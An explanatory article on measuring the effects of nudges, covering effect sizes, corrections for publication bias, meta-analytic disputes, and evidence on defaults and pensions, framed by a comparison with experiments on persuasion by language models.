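# Nudge effects, persuasion by language models, and whether nudge ethics covers both

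## What are a nudge and a persuasive conversation, and how are their effects measured?

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is set up, such as a reworded letter or a different pre-ticked box, that shifts what people do without removing any of their options. The idea entered public policy with Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008). Britain set up a Behavioural Insights Team in 2010, and the United States launched a federal team in 2015. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) cites a count of more than 200 such government units worldwide.

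Persuasion by language models is newer than nudging. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a person types. If instructed to persuade someone of a position, it will argue for that position for as long as the person keeps typing. Researchers have tested this kind of persuasion in experiments on tens of thousands of people.

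Nudges and persuasive conversations both influence people without forcing or paying them. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued about the ethics of nudging since Thaler and Sunstein proposed it, mostly with cafeterias and pension forms in mind. Whether their conclusions apply to persuasion by language models depends partly on how strong each kind of influence is. The strengths are hard to compare because nudge researchers and persuasion researchers measure effects in different units.

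### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein start with a story in which both the characters and the figures are invented. Carolyn, a director of school catering, finds that rearranging the cafeteria food raises or lowers consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. She cannot avoid influencing what students eat, because the food has to be in some order. Thaler and Sunstein use *choice architecture* to mean the way options are presented to people, including their order, defaults, wording and reminders. Anyone responsible for this is a choice architect, such as a doctor who describes two treatments or an employer who designs a pension form.

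Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in ..." without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. They add that people must be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food or taxing sweets is not, because a ban removes an option and a tax works through the price.

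Two pages later they define a nudge differently, as something that influences real people but that an "Econ", the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks, would ignore. A sign warning that a river is dangerous meets the first definition because it predictably keeps swimmers out, but it fails the second because a perfectly rational swimmer would heed it too. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, accept the first, wider definition and sort nudges by mechanism. Some trigger mental shortcuts, some block them (a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase, for instance), and some inform. A chatbot that supplies relevant facts might therefore count as an informing nudge under the wider definition, but it is not a nudge under the narrower one.

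*Libertarian paternalism*, the political view associated with nudges, holds that public and private institutions may steer people towards what makes them better off, "as judged by themselves", so long as they stay free to choose otherwise. Thaler and Sunstein call this paternalism "relatively weak, soft, and nonintrusive" because it neither blocks a choice nor significantly burdens it. An official can use nudges without holding this view, for example by sending a message that gets people to pay their taxes in order to raise public revenue. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff reserve the term for the advocacy of nudges that aim at the welfare of the person nudged.

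Nudges include quite different devices, the simplest of which is a reminder. One of the US government trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected tested a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan. An email trial with the same aim compared the usual message with a simplified, personalised reminder that stressed what the reader stood to lose and listed the steps to take.

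A social-norm message tells people what others do. Officials in Minnesota gave groups of taxpayers one of four messages: that taxes pay for schools and police, that people who don't comply risk punishment, that help with the forms was available, or that more than 90 percent of Minnesotans already complied in full. Thaler and Sunstein report that only the last message had a significant effect on compliance.

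A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Many American employees used to have to fill in a form to join their firm's pension plan. In one plan that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied in 2001, barely 20 percent had joined after three months and 65 percent after three years. Once the firm enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out, 90 percent were in the plan at once and more than 98 percent within three years. Very few people leave such plans, which Thaler and Sunstein take as a sign that automatic enrollment does not make workers save against their wishes, though they concede that inertia is part of the reason people stay.

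In the pension case, early participation rose by about 70 percentage points. The definition of a nudge doesn't limit how large its effect can be, but it does require that refusing the nudge take little effort or money.

### What happens in a persuasion experiment

In research on language models, a persuasive conversation is a typed exchange in which the model is instructed to move the other person, the *persuadee*, towards a set position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Each participant received one issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and wrote a few lines explaining their view. Participants were then randomly assigned either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them or to join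 a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted two to ten turns, a turn being one message and its reply. People stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average, although they needed only two turns to be paid. Immediately afterwards, they rated the same statements again.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. The rise in the persuaded group alone would be a poor measure, because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average rating rises from 50 to 62 after a persuasive chat and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The chat's effect is 10 points, because 2 points of the 12-point rise would have happened without it. Analysts also adjust for people's first ratings, which predict much of their final ratings, to get a more precise estimate.

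The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used an *active control*, in this case a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Both groups therefore spent time typing to a partner and answered the same attitude questions, so the novelty of chatting cannot explain a difference in their answers. But people who have just read ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess what result the experimenters hope to see, and may answer accordingly.

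The same kind of comparison can measure other effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), all participants talked with a persuasive model for at least three exchanges, and a randomly chosen group saw a warning first. The difference between the groups therefore measures how well the warning protects people, not how much the conversation itself persuades them.

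### Percentage points and Cohen's d

Researchers running a nudge trial usually record whether each person took an action, such as enrolling, and measure the effect as the difference between the percentages who did so with and without the nudge. In the government trials that DellaVigna and Linos analysed, an average of 17.2 percent of the control group did what the agency wanted, and the average nudge raised this by 1.4 *percentage points* (pp), to 18.6 percent. That is a relative increase of about 8 percent, a figure that can make the same effect sound larger.

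Persuasion researchers also report percentage points, but theirs are points on a rating scale from 0 to 100. A ten-point effect means that the average rating ended ten points higher than it would otherwise have been, not that ten people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone might have moved ten points without anyone crossing the midpoint, or a tenth of the group might have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't change.

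*Cohen's d* expresses both kinds of result in the same unit. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A ten-point shift in ratings is d = 0.4 if the standard deviation is 25 points, but only 0.25 if opinion is more divided and the standard deviation is 40. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb is that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

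For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts first calculate the odds, which are the share of people who act divided by the share who don't. At 17.2 percent the odds are 0.172/0.828, or 0.208. At 18.6 percent they are 0.186/0.814, or 0.229. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.10. Analysts then take its natural logarithm so that equal effects in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, give the example of a halving of the odds (0.5) and a doubling (2). These ratios average 1.25, but their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average zero.

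The last step rests on an assumption. Behind each yes or no, it supposes, lies a continuous inclination to act, which varies between people along a bell-shaped curve known as the logistic distribution. In its standard form that curve has a standard deviation of π/√3, about 1.81. Dividing the log odds ratio by this figure, which is the same as multiplying by √3 and dividing by π, gives d:

d = ln(1.10) × √3 / π ≈ 0.095 × 0.551 ≈ 0.05

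So the average government nudge has an effect about a quarter the size of what Cohen called small. But converting percentage points into d requires knowing the base rate, because a rise of 1.4 pp gives d = 0.03 when it starts from 50 percent and d = 0.49 when it starts from 1 percent. The conversion also assumes that the underlying inclination has a particular shape, which yes-or-no data alone cannot confirm.

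### How an average can mislead

*Publication bias* arises when studies with significant or welcome results are more likely to be published. By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5 percent of the time when the true effect is zero. This means the estimate must be at least about two standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

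In a hypothetical example, ten teams test the same nudge, whose true effect is 1 percentage point. Each team has about 700 people in each group and the base rate is 17 percent, so the standard error is about 2 points. Their estimates are −2, −1.5, −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 5, which average to the true effect of 1. But an estimate must exceed roughly 3.9 points to be statistically significant, and only the last two do. If every team calculates its estimate honestly but journals publish only those two, a reader who averages the published results gets 4.5 points, more than four times the true effect.

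Larger trials reduce the problem. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about half a point and the threshold for significance to about one point, and the results that exceed it would average around 1.5 points. Publication bias can come from researchers as well as journals. DellaVigna and Linos use the term to include cases where a researcher never writes up a null result, which statisticians call the file-drawer problem.

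*Preregistration* is the usual defence against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses, outcome and analysis, so that readers can check whether the reported result is the one they planned to test. The plan does not oblige anyone to publish, but it leaves a record of the study if they don't. In the 2026 work, Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four experiments, though not the follow-up survey months later. DellaVigna and Linos could find no preregistration for any of the 26 journal papers on nudges in their comparison. A large nudge effect from a journal therefore warrants more scepticism than a large effect from one of these persuasion experiments.

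A correct average can also mislead. *Heterogeneity* is variation in effects between studies beyond what sampling error produces. Ten trials with an average effect of one point might each have a true effect of one point, or nine might have no effect and the tenth an effect of ten points. An experiment that Thaler and Sunstein recount shows how such differences can arise. Nearly three hundred households in San Marcos, California, learned how their energy use compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, and light users began to use more. If a utility sent this message to one district of heavy users and another of light users, it could expect energy use to fall in the first and rise in the second, and the average effect would not describe either district.

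### The question of strength

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive condition moved opinion by 9.4 points on the 100-point scale. That looks like a much larger effect than 1.4 people in a hundred returning a form, even though the units differ.

Part of the case for nudging was that it is gentle; Thaler and Sunstein write of "the gentle power of nudges". An influence can be gentle because its effect is small or soon wears off, because it is easy to notice and decline, or because it leaves a person's reasoning undisturbed. Automatic enrolment in a pension has a very large effect that lasts for years, but it is gentle in that anyone can opt out with a form. A conversation with a language model may be gentle in one of these ways and not in another. If people judged nudges acceptable partly because they are gentle, does that judgement carry over to much stronger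 influence?

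## How large is the average nudge once unpublished results are allowed for?

In published studies, the average nudge has close to what Cohen called a medium effect. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled experiments on about 2.1 million people and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43. They first reported 0.45, then corrected their data, which now include 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The effects vary so much that the research-methods blog Data Colada questions whether their average is meaningful. If d = 0.43 held for a government letter that 17.2 percent of people would act on without the nudge, the nudge would raise that figure to about 31 percent, whereas the government trials in the previous section found a rise to 18.6 percent.

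Mertens and colleagues searched for unpublished studies as well as published ones, but no search can find a trial that nobody wrote up. The small studies in their collection reported larger effects than the big ones, which suggested that such trials existed. So they estimated the average under two assumptions about publication bias. It fell to 0.31 with moderate bias and 0.08 with severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe assumption, and they kept the uncorrected average as their main result. Their critics have mostly argued that the true average is near the bottom of that range, or below it.

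### How analysts correct for missing studies

Nobody can read the missing studies, so analysts have to infer them from patterns in the studies that did appear.

A *selection model* assumes that a study's chance of publication depends on whether its result is statistically significant. The model estimates how much less often non-significant results are published, and in effect gives the published ones extra weight to account for the missing ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a literature contains 18 significant studies averaging 5 percentage points and 2 non-significant studies averaging half a point. The plain average is 4.55 points. If non-significant results are only a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, those 2 studies represent 20, and the average over all 38 studies is 2.6 points.

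The "tenth" in this example would normally be estimated from the data. Chance should spread results smoothly on both sides of the significance threshold, so a sudden shortage just below it suggests that some results were not published. Mertens and colleagues instead fixed the publication probabilities in advance. Their figures of 0.31 and 0.08 are therefore the average effects if the bias is moderate or severe, respectively. They did not estimate which of the two is present.

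Another family of corrections relies on study size. If journals favour significant results, small studies exaggerate the effect more than large ones do. Analysts therefore plot each study's effect against its standard error and fit a line:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The slope, b₁, measures how much the imprecise studies exaggerate the effect, and Egger's test checks whether it differs from zero. The intercept, b₀, is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that it has no sampling error. For the Mertens data the slope is 2.10, which Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, call severe. A study with 50 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.2. At this slope, it would report an effect 0.42 larger than a perfectly precise study would, a difference nearly as large as the published average.

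The hypothetical nudge from the previous section, which had a true effect of 1 percentage point, can illustrate the method. When journals published only significant results, studies with a standard error of 2 points averaged 4.5 points, and studies with a standard error of half a point averaged about 1.5. A straight line through those two averages gives an estimate of 0.5 points at a standard error of zero, which in this example corrects too much. Statisticians call this version the precision-effect test, or PET. A variant called PEESE uses the squared standard error instead and gives 1.3 points from the same averages, which corrects too little.

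Another problem with using study size is that small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. A researcher who speaks to each participant in person cannot reach 10,000 people, but may well influence a larger share of participants than a letter would. In that case, adjusting for study size with the fitted line removes a real difference along with any publication bias. Statisticians call the pattern *small-study effects* because the pattern alone doesn't identify its cause.

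Maier and colleagues combined several corrections using robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which fits many models to the same data. The models differ in whether they assume that the average effect is exactly zero, whether they let the true effect vary between studies, and whether they assume no publication bias or correct for it with a selection model, PET or PEESE. Each model is weighted by how well it predicted the observed results, and the final estimate is the weighted average across all of them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, a 2025 study of health campaigns, cites simulations in favour of running such corrections even when the plot of studies looks symmetrical, because plots and Egger's test often fail to detect bias.

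### An undecided average

Maier and colleagues applied RoBMA to the Mertens data as a whole and then to three kinds of nudge separately. Information nudges make facts easier to find or understand, for example by telling people what their neighbours do. Structure nudges, such as defaults, change how the options are arranged. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend to do.

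| Nudges | Uncorrected d | Corrected d, all estimates | BF₀₁ | Corrected d, most precise only | BF₀₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.84 | 0.00 | 10.57 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.05 | 0.01 | 8.00 |

Maier and colleagues produced two sets of corrected figures because many studies contributed several estimates, and estimates from the same study are not independent. A selection model that accounted for this dependence was too demanding to compute at the time, so they ran the analysis once as if all the estimates were independent and once with only the most precise estimate from each study.

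BF₀₁ is a *Bayes factor*, the number of times more probable the data are if the average effect is zero than if it is not. The data favour zero when it is above 1 and an effect when it is below 1. By the usual rule of thumb, a value between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence for zero, and a value above 10 is strong evidence. For someone who initially thought a zero average effect as likely as not, the 33.84 for information nudges implies a 97 percent probability that their average effect is zero, and the 9.05 for assistance nudges implies 90 percent.

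For nudges as a whole, the Bayes factor is 0.95, which barely shifts the odds and leaves the probability of a zero average effect at 49 percent. The title of the letter, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", is accurate in the sense that the evidence doesn't establish an average effect. It is easy to misread as saying there is evidence of no average effect. Maier and colleagues report such evidence for information and assistance nudges, but not for structure nudges or for all nudges combined. When only the most precise estimates are included, the overall Bayes factor is 0.31, meaning the data are about three times as probable if nudges have an average effect as if they have none. Maier and colleagues call this weak evidence.

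The estimate of 0.04 averages results from models that fix the effect at exactly zero and models that allow a nonzero effect. The two groups carry roughly equal weight, so the average estimate from the models that allow an effect must be around 0.08.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, a letter that appeared on the same day, tried three other corrections on the same data:

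- A selection model devised by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy gave d = −0.01, with a standard error of 0.02.
- An average of only those studies with enough participants for adequate statistical power gave 0.07, with a standard error of 0.03.
- A method called trim and fill gave 0.08, also with a standard error of 0.03. It assumes that the plot of studies should be symmetrical, and adds invented studies on the sparse side until it is.

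The estimates of 0.07 and 0.08 are more than two standard errors above zero, so by the ordinary test they count as small positive effects. Szaszi and colleagues do not claim that nudges do nothing. They call 0.43 "implausibly large" and see no reason to expect large, consistent effects, with a few exceptions such as defaults. In their reply, Mertens and colleagues accepted that publication bias is an issue, according to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging?*

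### Two nudge units that kept every result

All of these corrections rely on guesses about which results are missing. DellaVigna and Linos had a complete set of trials from two American nudge units: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mostly with cities. Both units had kept a record of every trial since 2015, and by July 2019 they had run 165. Each trial had a report, whatever its result, and 87 percent of the trials had never appeared in an academic paper or working paper.

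The two units documented every protocol and result in internal registers, so no results were missing. DellaVigna and Linos could therefore average the results without modelling missing studies, and trials that had no effect counted as much as those that succeeded.

They dropped some trials to make the rest comparable: 13 that were not randomised, 15 without a clear control group, 3 that used money and 8 whose main outcome was not a yes or no. They also excluded two nudges that changed a default. That left 126 trials of 241 nudges on more than 23 million people. For comparison, they applied the same rules to the trials in two earlier meta-analyses, which left 26 journal papers with 74 nudges and 505,337 people.

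The journal nudges raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points on average, from a base of 26.0 percent. The government nudges raised it by 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.3, so the effect is small but clearly above zero. A few large successes raise both averages considerably. The median effect was 4.1 points for the journal nudges and 0.5 points for the government nudges.

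A typical journal nudge went to 484 people and a typical government nudge to 10,006. For a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be at least about 6.3 points with the journal sample, but only 0.8 points with the government sample. The typical journal trial was smaller than the hypothetical trials in the previous section, in which only overestimates reached significance.

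The journal papers show the expected signs of selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos calculated the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) for the strongest result in each paper. Results count as significant from 1.96 upwards. Nine papers had a t-statistic between 1.96 and 2.96, and only two had one between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such drop below the threshold. Based on patterns like these, a selection model estimated that papers with no significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as papers with one.

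DellaVigna and Linos surveyed academics and nudge-unit staff before releasing their results. The median academic expected an average effect of 7.0 points in the journal papers and 4.0 in the government trials. The median nudge-unit employee expected 1.95 points in the government trials, close to the actual average. These answers suggest that many academics did not think their trials were too small to detect realistic effects, since a researcher who expects a 7-point effect has little reason to recruit 10,000 people.

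Between 2020 and 2022, DellaVigna and Linos changed their explanation of the gap. In the 2020 working paper, they wrote that publication bias, made worse by small samples, could account for all of it. They based this on a regression like the one behind Egger's test, which predicted about the same effect, roughly 1 point, for a perfectly precise trial in either collection. Their selection model already suggested that publication bias explained a smaller share. It lowered the journal average from 8.7 to 3.2 points, which closes about three quarters of the gap.

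The version published in *Econometrica* in 2022 gives more weight to the selection model. The corrected journal average is 3.9 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication. Their estimate is 66 percent in a model that ignores the type of nudge and 77 percent in one that accounts for it. Most of the remainder comes from differences in the nudges used. The journal experiments more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice, while the government units mostly sent emails, letters and postcards. All these shares are rough. The 66 percent estimate has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so the data are compatible with selective publication explaining anything from a modest part of the gap to all of it.

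Some simulations in the 2022 paper separate the effect of small samples from the effect of selection. DellaVigna and Linos took the distribution of effects they had estimated for the government nudges, which averages 1.4 points, and imposed the journals' conditions on it:

- With the journals' small samples but no selection, the average stayed at 1.4 points.
- With selection but the government's large samples, it rose to 2.4 points.
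- With small samples and selection together, it rose to 3.4 points.

Small samples make single results unreliable, but they distort the average only if someone then filters the results. Researchers had turned 16 of the 126 government trials, which had large samples, into academic papers, and significant results were over-represented among those 16. Their average effect was still 0.97 points, no higher than in the full set, because chance can inflate results only slightly in trials that large.

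Part of the gap may also come from differences in whom the trials reached and what they counted. *Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 randomised trials, found smaller effects among people who were unlikely to act anyway, and where researchers measured the outcome broadly. A broad measure accounts for people switching from one option to another. For example, a reminder may lead people to get vaccinated at one clinic instead of another, which raises that clinic's count but not the total number of vaccinations.

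The average effect in the government trials is similar to the corrected estimates from the Mertens data. The previous section converted the rise of 1.4 points in the government trials into d = 0.05. DellaVigna and Linos also calculated each effect as a log odds ratio before averaging, and got 0.27, which converts to d = 0.15. The second figure is higher because trials with low base rates count for more in it. So the average government nudge is between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on whether the effects are converted before or after averaging, and Maier and colleagues' two overall estimates were 0.04 and 0.11. The comparison is limited because the government trials contain almost no defaults and the Mertens data contain many. Even so, the similarity is some reassurance that the statistical corrections are not badly wrong, because the government figure needed no correction.

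DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural science can achieve, because agencies could seldom change defaults, and an agency that tests several versions of a letter can then use the best one. They also point out that rewording a letter costs almost nothing, so even a small effect can be worth the effort.

### Corrected estimates from 2025 and 2026

One later group applied similar corrections to a larger collection, pooling 14 existing meta-analyses of nudges that covered 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The 2026 review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports the group's uncorrected average as d = 0.27. The average was 0.29 after Bayesian averaging across models of publication bias, and 0.004 after a correction for small-study effects. It is hard to have much confidence in either corrected figure, because both methods were designed for single studies, and here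 the data points are averages that already include any exaggeration in their studies. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, adds that most of the 14 meta-analyses rated low or critically low for methodological quality.

In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) found a small average effect after adjusting for publication bias. Across 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses of interventions in health, finance and sustainability, the adjustment reduced the average from 0.173 to 0.063. The data were still about 140 times more probable if the interventions had some effect than if they had none. The collection includes financial incentives and "boosts", which train people to make better decisions, as well as nudges, so 0.063 is not an estimate for nudges alone.

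Corrected averages tend to be lower for single kinds of behaviour. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports a corrected average of 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.033.

The strongest evidence for an average of zero comes from climate research. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that encouraged people to do things such as save energy, recycle or drive less, without paying or compelling them. They used a newer version of RoBMA that, unlike the one available to Maier and colleagues in 2022, can handle several estimates from one study. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from d = 0.093 in the direction of greener behaviour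 to 0.000. The Bayes factor was 63.5 in favour of zero, which corresponds to a probability of about 98 percent that the average effect is zero.

That verdict depends heavily on PET, the straight-line method that overcorrected in the worked example above. PET received nearly all the weight in the final average. When Hardaker and colleagues removed PET and PEESE and kept only the selection models, the estimate rose to 0.064 and the Bayes factor fell to 0.78, which is inconclusive. They report that PET fits the data well but accept that part of the adjustment may reflect small-study effects other than publication bias.

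Most of the 144 estimates concern information, comparisons with other people, or attempts to engage people with the issue. Hardaker and colleagues class only 11 as nudges, using a narrower definition than Thaler and Sunstein's first one. For those 11, the corrected average is 0.169, and the Bayes factor of 0.60 is again inconclusive. For the 53 estimates on information, the average is practically zero and the Bayes factor is 29.5, much like the result for information nudges in the Mertens data.

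Effects this small are also very hard to tell apart from zero. In the climate studies with more than 500 people per group, the uncorrected average effect was 0.028. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial would need at least 40,100 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and only 8 of the 17 estimates from these studies came from samples that large.

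## What does an average near zero hide?

An average near zero can hide a few nudges that work very well and some that backfire. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the average of the Mertens data is meaningless, with or without a correction for publication bias, because the studies have too little in common.

### Dishes of the day and plates of pasta

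Simmons and colleagues looked up the smallest and largest effects among the reminders and among the food nudges. The smallest reminder effect, d = −0.12, comes from a study of Danish students whose menu labelled the vegetarian option "dish of the day". Four of 37 chose it with the label, compared with 7 of 47 without. The largest reminder effect, d = 1.18, comes from a trial that texted teenagers twice a day about going to bed on time. The texts had no significant effect on the 46 teenagers as a group, but the 20 non-Hispanic white participants slept longer. Only their result entered the meta-analysis. Mertens and colleagues say they asked the original researchers for the other teenagers' results and got no reply.

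The largest food effect, d = 3.08, comes from a campus cafeteria that served pasta in its standard portion on five days and in a portion 50 percent larger on five others, at the same price. Customers who got more pasta ate more. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the study, told Simmons and colleagues that "there was no nudge" in it, since customers could not choose the size. The lowest food effect, d = −0.24, comes from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Fewer people chose them, as the researchers had expected, so it is unclear whether the effect should count as negative. The two effects average 1.42, which would not help predict either result.

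Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agree that the nudges differ greatly and that the portion study is not technically a nudge, but they used the Mertens data unchanged because they were checking that analysis. With hindsight, they would have titled their letter "No Overall Evidence", because they never meant that all nudges fail. They still defend pooling because a policymaker considering nudges in healthcare, for example, wants to know what effect to expect. Pooling also tempers extreme results from tiny studies, much as a diner trusts 4.7 stars from 200 reviews over 5 stars from two. When they apply it to the bedtime texts, the estimate shrinks from 1.18 to 0.07.

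Simmons and colleagues answered that this confuses an average of things that vary with a meaningless average. If one structure is 2 storeys high, another is 2 metres high and a third is twice as tall as Taylor Swift, the three numbers average 2 with no variation, but that average is meaningless because the units differ. The heights of a family in inches do vary, and their average is meaningful.

The pasta study also shows how Cohen's d can fail as a common unit. Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who runs Replication Index, points out that everyone who finished their pasta got the same score, the amount served. Scores therefore varied little between customers, and the small standard deviation made d enormous. If the outcome is calories in the whole meal, d is about 0.80.

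Maier and colleagues are right that 20 teenagers are too few to justify expecting an effect of 1.18. But 0.07 is a better forecast only if the effects of other reminders, such as a label on a canteen dish, help predict the effect of bedtime texts.

### Do many nudges backfire?

Simmons and colleagues also doubted that the average could be zero, because some nudges plainly have large effects and others would have to backfire to balance them.

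The corrected models imply that many nudges backfire, and Schimmack's reanalysis, published in September 2026, explains why. The model used by Maier and colleagues and the selection model in the letter by Szaszi and colleagues both assume that true effects follow a bell curve, which is symmetrical around its average. Maier and colleagues estimate that average at 0.04 and the standard deviation of true effects, after correcting for publication bias, at 0.32. With those values, about 45 percent of nudges have a negative true effect, and about one in seven backfires by more than 0.3. Yet 91 percent of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. For the models to be right, researchers must have found many nudges that backfired and left them unpublished.

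Schimmack suggests instead that nudges may rarely backfire, and that most have true effects close to zero while a minority have moderate or large ones. This distribution would also produce many small positive results, few negative ones and a long tail of large ones, even with little or no suppression. The published data cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict few published negative results. The explanations differ in how many negative results they predict went unpublished, and the data include only studies that were published and located.

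To avoid assuming a bell curve, Schimmack used a method called z-curve on the positive results alone. Their average effect, adjusted for selection, was d = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). This average leaves out every study whose result went the wrong way, so it doesn't estimate the effect of the average nudge or how often nudges fail, which an official choosing one also needs to know.

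The method also doesn't show that selection for significance was weak. Of the positive results, 66 percent were significant, compared with the model's estimate of 46 percent without selection. The interval around that estimate runs from 17 to 73 percent, so there may have been no selection or a lot of it.

The complete record of nudge-unit trials is more informative here, and its average effect is well above the median, which fits the lopsided distribution Schimmack describes. DellaVigna and Linos concluded that the usual bell-curve assumption is too restrictive and would bias the estimates. But they also found selective publication in the journal papers, so the lopsided distribution probably explains only part of the shortage of negative results.

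Other assumptions change the results again. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) fits a model to the Mertens data that allows for p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its result is significant. It estimates that p-hacking offset 54 percent of the bias from selective publication. This can happen if p-hacking allows studies with modest estimates to be published when otherwise only studies with very large ones would have been.

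### Defaults

The best-documented strong nudges are defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, uptake was higher under opt-out by d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points, nearly twenty times the nudge-unit average, which excludes defaults.

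The effects of defaults also vary greatly. In 46 of the comparisons the default had a significant positive effect, in ten it had no significant effect, and in two it backfired. Sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in results. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

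It is less clear how much publication bias inflates the 0.68. The trim-and-fill method suggested that studies with unusually large effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their own bias checks because the studies differ so much. Maier and colleagues' corrected estimates for structure nudges, the category that includes defaults, were far lower.

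An opt-in form also has a default, since people who do nothing stay out. The gap between opt-out and opt-in rates therefore combines the opt-out default's push towards the option with the opt-in default's push away from it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment in which 82 percent of participants agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default and 42 percent when it was not. When participants had to choose without any default, 79 percent agreed. Nearly all of the 40-point gap came from the opt-in default lowering agreement.

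### From enrolling to saving

Much of the field evidence on defaults comes from workplace pensions. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 articles on employers ranging from small British firms to the US Army. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 26 to 91 percentage points within a year. After two to five years the increase was smaller, at 12 to 36 points, but still far larger than the effect of a typical letter.

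Automatic enrolment has a much more modest effect on the amount people save. At the firm that Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment at a default rate of 3 percent raised average contributions by 1.1 percent of income among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months. At 26 months the increase was 0.5 percent of income. Some employees who would have chosen a higher rate stay at the default, which offsets part of the gain from those who would have saved nothing.

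A higher default rate does not necessarily solve the problem. Beshears and colleagues studied a British firm that set the default contribution rate at 12 percent of income, which was probably a poor choice for employees because the firm matched only contributions above that level. After a year, 25 percent of employees were still at the default rate. In earlier studies of plans with a 3 percent default, the share was between 33 and 71 percent after roughly comparable periods.

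*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) confirmed the fading with data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment produced the familiar gains at 12 months. By 36 months, these had shrunk and the average increase in savings was modest, but savings had become significantly less unequal.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, also counted what happens when people change jobs. They studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They first estimated the extra saving in the style of early studies, by extrapolating from the first year and assuming that 85 percent of people would accept the yearly increases. The result was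 2.6 percent of income. The full calculation gave 0.6 percent, which on a salary of $40,000 is $240 a year instead of $1,040.

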